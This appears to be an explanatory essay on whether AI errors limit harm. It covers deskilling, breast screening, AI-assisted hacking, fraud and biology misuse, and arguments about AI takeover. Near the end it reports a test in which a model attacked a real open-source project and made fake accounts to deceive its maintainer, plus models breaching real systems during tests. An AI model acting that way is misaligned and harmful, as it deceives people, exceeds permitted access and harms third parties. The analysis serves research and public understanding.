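Two opinions are most useful when they rest on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If there is only one opinion and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. If both opinions come from the same X-ray, the second adds much less.

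In their model, the person doesn't allow for this. She treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own and so counts the shared evidence twice. Let H and A be the amounts of information that the person and the AI have, P the information available beforehand, and λ the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared error of the person's estimate, with the AI's help, is then

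1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

The first term is what the error would be if the two opinions really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(P + H), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(P + A). With P and H both set to 1, as in the paper's charts, the best choice depends on A and λ as follows:

| Share of the AI's information that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
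|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | A below 1.55 | A above 1.55 |
| 67% | A below 0.68 | A from 0.68 to 1.10 | A above 1.10 |
| 85% | A below 1 | Never | A above 1 |

At 67% overlap, an AI that knows half as much as the person makes her less accurate, one that knows as much makes her more accurate, and one that knows 20% more should work without her. If she combined the evidence correctly, she would always gain from the AI and always add something to it. The case for leaving her out therefore depends on her combining the two opinions incorrectly, which training or a better display might correct. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

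### Reviewers who are out of practice

That model holds the person's skill constant, but skill may decline as AI takes over routine work. Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an "irony of automation" in 1983. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains it, the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after they began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall. *From Future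 of Work to Future of Workers* reports that cancer specialists' judgement declined in a similar way over a year, which early gains from AI had hidden.

Bauer's 2026 model, which builds on the one by Singh and colleagues, shows why a more reliable AI may make this worse. People work through a share h of the cases themselves, and the AI fails in a share π of cases. They learn from the failures they work on, at a rate φ, and forget at a rate γ when they leave cases to the AI. Their skill stays constant when φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives

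h = γ / (φπ + γ)

When the AI fails less often, π falls and h rises, so people have to do more cases themselves to keep their skill. Bauer's rough values for radiology are φ = 0.40, γ = 0.45 and a failure rate of 10%, which makes h 92%. If the failure rate fell to 1%, h would be 99%, leaving the AI only 1% of cases.

Those high percentages come from the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they learned half as much from checking a correct answer as from a failure, radiologists would need to work through 67% of cases. Radiologists presumably learn something from ordinary scans, so the direction of the result is more believable than the 92%. Singh and colleagues reach a less one-sided conclusion, that firms may involve workers most when AI is moderately reliable, because an AI that hardly ever fails seldom needs a backup.

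An employer may knowingly let skills lapse because practice costs money. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulated organizations whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Each organization chooses how much practice and training to pay for:

| | With the weakest checker | With the strongest checker |
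|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Errors missed during interruptions | 23.0% | 41.3% |

The organization with the strongest checker misses fewer errors overall, but it has stopped giving its staff routine practice, so they catch few errors when the checker first fails. These interruptions take up a fifth of the time in the simulation. On these figures, this organization suffers more harm in total if an error during an interruption does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an error at other times.

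The difference is largest at the start of an interruption. Retraining begins at once, and after ten periods the gap in detection has shrunk from 53 percentage points to 6. Staff can also accept more false alarms in the meantime. If they flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organization with the strongest checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. Another remedy is to require practice, as regulators already do in some jobs. An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

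Even reviewers with practice may not pay attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

### Why AI helped in Swedish breast screening

Some arrangements of people and AI do work well. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier report on the trial,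 found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

The detection rates make AI look slightly better than it is. Each rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer between screenings (82 against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early is the purpose of screening, but some might never have harmed the patient. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so, although the number of the lowest-grade kind did not increase.

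In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% of mammograms scored 10, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. The radiologists could therefore skip most second readings and keep them for the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

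A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but only on the roughly 30% of mammograms with the highest scores. Radiologists looked at the image without the marks first, which gave them a chance to find a cancer the AI had missed, or to see that a suspicious area was harmless, before the marks drew their attention.

However, the radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers, so they tried to use automation bias rather than eliminate it. The AI's training data also included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. In the terms of Amin and colleagues' model, this should reduce the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's.

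Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The researchers could stop the trial if cancer detection fell too low. They also monitored how many women were called back, since a drop could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show which mattered most. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of a quite different arrangement, which did better than the usual method. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. In both arrangements, the AI could flag a cancer but could not dismiss a mammogram that no radiologist had read.

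Other hospitals may not get the same results. The Swedish trial used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers didn't record ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the AI made more errors for some ethnic groups. In the British study, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers in past mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. But when 12 sites ran it on new cases, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to adjust the threshold for raising an alarm.

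The Swedish trial also kept its radiologists in practice. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so they did about half their sessions without it. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI in every session would lose that practice. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. The trial enrolled women for only 20 months, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors radiologists would catch after ten years of using it.

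## Do an AI's mistakes protect us from people who misuse it?

When a criminal relies on a faulty AI, its mistakes may save the victim. A swindler may send a letter that fools nobody, and a would-be poisoner may waste months on instructions that don't work. Mistakes are also harder for criminals to deal with, because they can't openly ask a specialist to check the AI's advice, and a failed attempt may lead the police to them. According to this argument, an AI that is often wrong is little help to criminals, so its mistakes protect us.

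The argument works much better for some crimes than for others, depending mainly on whether one success among many attempts is enough and on how quickly and easily the criminal learns that an attempt has failed.

### What a failed attempt costs

An AI that usually fails will probably succeed eventually if it can keep trying, but a criminal may not be able to keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the criminal caught with probability d, and otherwise costs nothing. The chance S of succeeding before getting caught is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of having to try again and then succeeding:

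S = p + (1 − p − d)S

which gives

S = p / (p + d)

The table uses invented figures to show what happens when the AI becomes half as reliable:

| Chance that an attempt gets the criminal caught | Eventual success if 5% of attempts work | Eventual success if 2.5% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 96% |
| 1% | 83% | 71% |
| 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% | 5% |

Halving the AI's reliability hardly changes a criminal's chances if failed attempts carry little risk of capture, but nearly halves them if half of all attempts end in capture.

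Victims are also safer when each attempt takes longer. If an attempt takes a minute and a failure is obvious at once, a method that works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in an hour. If each attempt takes three weeks, the same 60 attempts take nearly three and a half years.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

An AI's mistakes protect us least against computer intrusion, because an intruder can try many targets and usually learns within seconds whether something worked. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical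 manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. So the hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

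Checking the AI's work doesn't seem to have taken the hackers much time. In one example from Anthropic, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. An invented password also fails the first time anyone tries it. If "a handful" means five, the hackers got into one in six of their 30 targets, and at that rate they had a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. Anthropic stopped them by noticing the sustained activity and banning their accounts.

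Anthropic is the only source for most of this account, and outside researchers doubted that the AI had worked so independently. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen, quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, thought the need to correct invented logins suggested advanced automation rather than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publishing it. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI made thousands in total, often several per second.

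The exact percentage matters less to potential victims than the dispute suggests. If the hackers are limited by their own working time, an AI that does a share s of the work lets them take on 1/(1 − s) times as many targets. That is ten times as many at 90%, five times at 80% and still twice as many at 50%. Ajao likewise thought the campaign was concerning even if Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's autonomy.

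### Attacks in 2026

The obstacle Anthropic described has since shrunk, but AI mistakes still sometimes ruin an operation. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker who let an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek choose targets and attack them. None of the agent's attacks succeeded, but by attacking manually, the hacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent also accidentally made the hacker's own files public. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the hacker had given the models.

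That accident is a clear case of an AI's mistake protecting people. The failed attacks are weaker evidence, because Unit 42 attributes their failure to the targets' security settings and thinks less careful organizations would have been vulnerable. A human expert might have failed against the same settings.

Another attacker did far better in a ransomware attack, in which criminals break into a company's systems and demand payment, according to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. A person set the goals and made the important decisions, and AI agents got through the company's defences in less than ten hours. Human teams would normally take about two weeks. The company's controls blocked one attempt to plant hidden access, but the agents had set up several other ways to stay in. In a separate case, agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical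 problems without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

In November 2026, a year after Anthropic's report, Google announced the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws with no person involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system studies newly released security fixes and attacks organizations that haven't installed them. Google found it on a server the attackers had left exposed. The server also held data stolen from victims, though people may have helped steal it.

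Google adds that today's attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. An attacker has to succeed only once to break in, but has to avoid mistakes the whole time to stay hidden, because a single careless action can alert the victim. An AI's mistakes should therefore be a bigger problem for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year than for a thief who needs access for only ten hours.

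### Twice as many known flaws

Intruders usually get in through stolen passwords or through vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone do what the software's makers never intended. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded for 2026 by mid-November. About 48,000 were recorded for all of 2025, and attackers exploited barely 1% of those, according to the security firm VulnCheck (2026).

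In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. This low share doesn't show that AI failed to turn the rest into attacks. Attackers ignored nearly all vulnerabilities even before AI found any, because they have little use for more once they have one good way in. People who wanted the flaws fixed may also have found most of the 1,061.

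Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, they exploit more of them as the total grows. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that, by Google's count, exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Google suggests that most of the growth came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, possibly with AI's help. These counts also don't measure the number of victims. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a campaign in August, probably AI-assisted, that hit hundreds of organizations through two flaws in one company's printing software.

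Defenders also benefit from being able to retry easily. A software company can have an AI search its code thousands of times, discard the false alarms and fix the real flaws before anyone else finds them. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme that uses its models to look for software flaws. VulnCheck counted only 126 that had become published vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that leading AI models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

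Sam Rubin of Unit 42 disagrees. According to CyberScoop, he told reporters that AI had ended a period of relative balance, and his team believes the advantage has moved to attackers. Both men work for companies that sell security products. Garrity counts flaws and measures how soon attackers use them, while Rubin worries about how fast an intruder can move through a company's network. Garrity's figures give some support to Rubin's worry, since the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

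Defenders have the harder task in one respect. If a software company's AI finds 99 of the 100 flaws in its program, the program is still vulnerable, while an attacker may need an AI that finds only one. But the company can start searching before it releases the program, and each repair protects everyone who installs it. The outcome depends a good deal on how fast customers install repairs, which doesn't depend on how often the attacker's AI is wrong.

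AI's mistakes can even make more work for defenders. In October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited these flaws then appeared online. None worked, but security staff had to check each one. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written attack programs are now common whenever a flaw gets a lot of attention.

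### Fraud and persuasion

A swindler can make money despite a very low success rate if each attempt is cheap enough. Suppose a letter written by a person costs $1 and 1 in 1,000 brings in money, while a letter written by an AI costs one cent and only 1 in 10,000 does. The AI's letters succeed a tenth as often, but the swindler spends $100 per victim instead of $1,000.

An obviously false letter can even help a swindler. Cormac Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), argued that only the most gullible people answer an absurd story, so swindlers don't spend hours writing to people who will never pay. An AI that can carry on the correspondence for almost nothing removes much of this work, so swindlers can pursue more sceptical people as well.

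AI-written messages aren't necessarily worse than human ones. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers to see how many would click on a link:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic junk mail | 12% |
| Written by human experts for the recipient | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
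| Researched and written by AI, with a person's help | 56% |

The AI compiled an inaccurate profile for only 4% of the volunteers, and such a mistake spoils one email without affecting the others. The experiment had about 25 people in each group, which is too few to show that AI and experts are equally good but enough to show that both did far better than generic junk mail. Someone who clicks on a link also hasn't yet handed over any money, and a bank may still stop the payment, or a relative may ask what it is for.

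A false statement may not count as a failure to a political propagandist, because an invented statistic can still persuade readers who don't notice it is false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes research in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

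Propagandists can also work on a large scale. TechRadar reports that Google found a contractor building a platform to run thousands of fake personas through more than 100,000 accounts. We don't know how many people such personas would convince. Using many accounts gives a website more chances to notice a pattern, so mistakes that make the personas resemble one another could still expose them.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

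An AI's mistakes may protect people more in biology, where a project has many steps, a failure may take days or weeks to show, and a beginner may not know which step went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They arranged for the models' safety filters for dangerous subjects to be switched off.

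The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants could retry as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks:

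| | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks. It seemed to help with growing cells, where participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, although the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among regular attenders. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached that stage. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

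A large part of the difficulty in assembling DNA was that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and the novices weren't good at noticing. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. People who used the AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

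The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only nine people in the two groups combined did. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The completion rates also don't show how likely a novice is to make a dangerous virus. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn that success under these conditions doesn't mean someone could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole project. An AI's mistakes offer less protection against trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice but also need less help.

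Newer models may give quite different results. GPT-5 came out late in the trial, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology models that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, which the trial's models did badly. They also expect people to get better at using AI, and say their results shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate. Easier interfaces and automated laboratory equipment could help people who lack the manual skill.

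### How long can mistakes protect people?

An AI's mistakes protect us best when every step has to succeed, when a failure is slow to appear or uses up something scarce, and when the user can't tell good advice from bad. A novice in a laboratory meets all these conditions. Someone sending fraudulent emails meets hardly any of them, and an intruder meets them mainly when trying to stay hidden.

These conditions are changing at different speeds. In computer intrusion, hackers had to check an AI's work for invented results, but about a year later there was a system that attacks without anyone checking. METR's time horizons for software tasks have also grown quickly, and agents that can complete longer tasks should be able to carry out more of the steps in an intrusion.

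Laboratory work will probably change more slowly, because better advice doesn't make cells grow faster or a beginner's hands steadier. But the trial's novices often failed because of wrong information, which a better model can correct. A null result from the summer of 2025 is therefore weak reassurance at the end of 2026, especially about the steps where the models' errors held people back most.

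Developers are also trying to fix these mistakes, because they harm honest users too. If a model stops making up DNA sequences when it helps medical researchers, people who misuse it will benefit as well. Refusing dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse can keep working as models improve. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and had led it to disable an account it believes was linked to the hacker whose agent exposed the files. But the hacker used DeepSeek, which Unit 42 says has minimal safety controls, to run the autonomous attacks.

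## Would mistakes stop an AI that pursued harmful aims of its own?

A criminal with a faulty AI can check its work, discard what fails and try again. An AI that pursued harmful aims of its own would have to catch its own mistakes and hide them from the people who could switch it off. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users didn't intend. Some researchers fear that misaligned AI could take control of the world. Others think a mistake would expose it long before then.

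### How an imperfect AI could win

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let it dominate the world. He imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers", far better than people at skills such as hacking, planning and designing better AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could win without superpowers, because systems only about as capable as people could still overpower us by working together in huge numbers.

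The two arguments share most of their premises, and each needs only one version of premise 3:

| Premise | What it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Some AI systems have aims that overpowering people would serve | Harmful aims, but no particular ability |
| 2. The side that is stronger in what decides the contest, such as money, weapons and allies, usually wins despite its mistakes | Nothing, since this is a claim about contests |
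| 3a. AI becomes far better than people at the decisive skills (Bostrom) | Superiority |
| 3b. AI becomes about as good as people and vastly more numerous (Karnofsky) | Numbers and speed |
| 4. The AI systems act together instead of helping people against one another | Coordination, unless a single AI is strong enough alone |
| 5. They gain computers, money and weapons before people can shut them down | Access, and secrecy until they have it |

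Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, which is less certain now that models reason at length before they answer. If each copy needs 100 times as much as he assumed, the same computers could run a few million copies, roughly the number of people in the US armed forces.

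Karnofsky assumes premise 1 to ask what would follow from it, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed case of sabotage in tests of four models working as coding assistants on safety research. Neither result shows that a model has aims it would pursue from one task to the next.

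Mistakes matter most to premise 5, where having many copies can hurt the AI. A million failures in research do little harm if one copy makes a discovery that benefits the others, but one careless copy can expose a whole conspiracy. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away in a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The true figure could be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and might all keep the secret or all betray it. People would also have to notice the slip and act on it. Karnofsky expects that the copies would mostly behave until they had a real chance of winning, and that scattered incidents wouldn't persuade the world to stop using AI.

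### People with tools, and institutions in the way

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and object to visions that treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Karnofsky comes close to treating AI this way when he asks readers to imagine a vast population of skilled people on another planet attacking us over the internet.

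Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on power rather than intelligence. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors could, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is another tool, so a misaligned AI would have to beat a team of people who also use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think such teams are already close to the best possible performance in some of the skills that would decide a contest. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, summarizing their argument, explains that many tasks have a high "irreducible error". If even a perfect forecaster would get 30% of elections wrong, and a good team of people gets 32% wrong, an AI could beat the team by only two percentage points, however intelligent it became. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have a similarly limited advantage in persuasion, at least when the aim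 is to make people act against their own interests. They think chess is a misleading comparison because speed rarely matters as much outside games.

Institutions are a further obstacle. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Kapoor argues that even a capable system has power only if people and institutions make choices that give it power. An AI can't move a bank's money until somebody connects it to the bank's accounts. Institutions can be slow to make such changes. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity because factories had to redesign their buildings and routines around it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also stresses the big gap between a model that does well on tests and a useful product.

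A takeover would therefore take many steps, against opponents with similar tools, and the AI would have to avoid any blunder that gave it away. It also might not get a second attempt if it tried to seize a data centre and failed, whereas a fraudster who sends a bad email can send another.

This is a strong case against a sudden takeover by an AI only a little more capable than people, but a weaker one against an AI that can use a small advantage many times. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets of equal size has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. An AI could get rich that way, although money alone wouldn't give it control of anything people were determined to keep.

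Critics also doubt that people are so close to the best possible performance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will, and offers chess as a parallel. For some years after a computer beat the world champion, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today the person adds almost nothing.

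The deepest disagreement is about whether people could trust the AI systems they use for defence. If most systems do what their users want, people can use them to watch for the few that don't, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people would keep the advantage. People would lose this defence if the systems they relied on were misaligned too, as Karnofsky supposes in premise 4. A commenter on the essay *The Problem* points out that if human-level AI exists for several years before vastly superhuman AI, the superhuman systems will arrive in a very different world from ours. Those years would help people only if the earlier systems were trustworthy.

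### Are hallucinations only a temporary protection?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accept that mistakes hold today's systems back. An online supplement to the book, *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), traces hallucinations to the way developers train models to produce text like the text people write. Lawyers fill their briefs with cases and never write that they don't know the case law, so when a model doesn't know a relevant case, an invented one looks more like a real brief than an admission of ignorance would.

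Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI's unreliability is a serious limitation. Building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with very few errors, and a system that makes things up is poorly suited to that. But they expect somebody to build more reliable AI eventually, either by improving language models or by inventing a new kind of system. Reliability problems could hold AI back for years, or reliability could be "the last piece of the puzzle", so that achieving it would suddenly make AI far more capable. A sudden change is quite plausible, because even a small improvement in the reliability of each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long task.

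If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, mistakes do protect people from today's AI, and the danger they describe depends on an improvement whose timing nobody can predict. They also assume that the improvement will go far enough. Developers have a strong commercial reason to pursue it, but in the Princeton tests of agents, reliability had improved much more slowly than average success. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the problem has lasted for years despite the rewards for solving it, which could mean that it is unusually hard to solve.

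The argument also assumes that more reliable AI will still have the wrong aims. This isn't obvious, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat hallucinations as a sign of misalignment as well as a weakness. The user wants a usable legal brief, and the model produces something that resembles one. If developers fixed this by getting models to care about whether their answers are true, they would also correct part of the misalignment. Attaching a database of real cases would reduce mistakes without improving the model's aims. The argument is much stronger if most progress comes from fixes like the database.

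### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, an AI made a serious mistake that did alert people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was then its normal practice. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations unconnected with the exercise. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

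In the most serious run, after failing with the intended methods, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real open-source software project was part of the simulated network and submitted harmful code to it. When the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, rejected the code, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

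Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have had aims of its own. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model stayed focused on the assigned task throughout, although Anthropic called the model's deception "a severe form of dishonesty". The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI would try to take power, but good evidence that a flawed system can act harmfully without anyone telling it to. The model's mistake also didn't protect the maintainer, because it was the reason Mythos 5 attacked that project.

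Both organizations then replayed the incident in simulations to see what would have stopped the model. Anthropic added a warning to the model's notes that its actions could harm real people. When the warning came before the attack, Mythos 5 started the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once an attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2% of replays, or 5% if Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", meaning the model's own progress notes made the plan look like one it had already approved.

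Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found even less effect from such warnings. They gave the model a summary of earlier work with as many as 16 changes, each suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. These replays began when the model was about to submit the code, which may be why the warnings had less effect than Anthropic's early ones.

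When the researchers simply asked Mythos 5 about the same situation, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. The model could therefore reach the right answer, but during the task it often found bad reasons to think the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

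Other models had similar faults to a lesser degree. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that three other models started the attack in 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm.

### Which failures do people notice?

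Mythos 5's attack was noticeable because it needed a person's approval. A maintainer had to read the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened some of it in a secure environment built for such files. Even so, the unauthorized activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI detected it, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. The attack might have succeeded with a more convincing account or a less careful maintainer.

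People missed some other failures for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations affected hadn't noticed, and that Anthropic couldn't reach the other. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude did much of the reviewing, so the search would be less reliable if models hid one another's failures.

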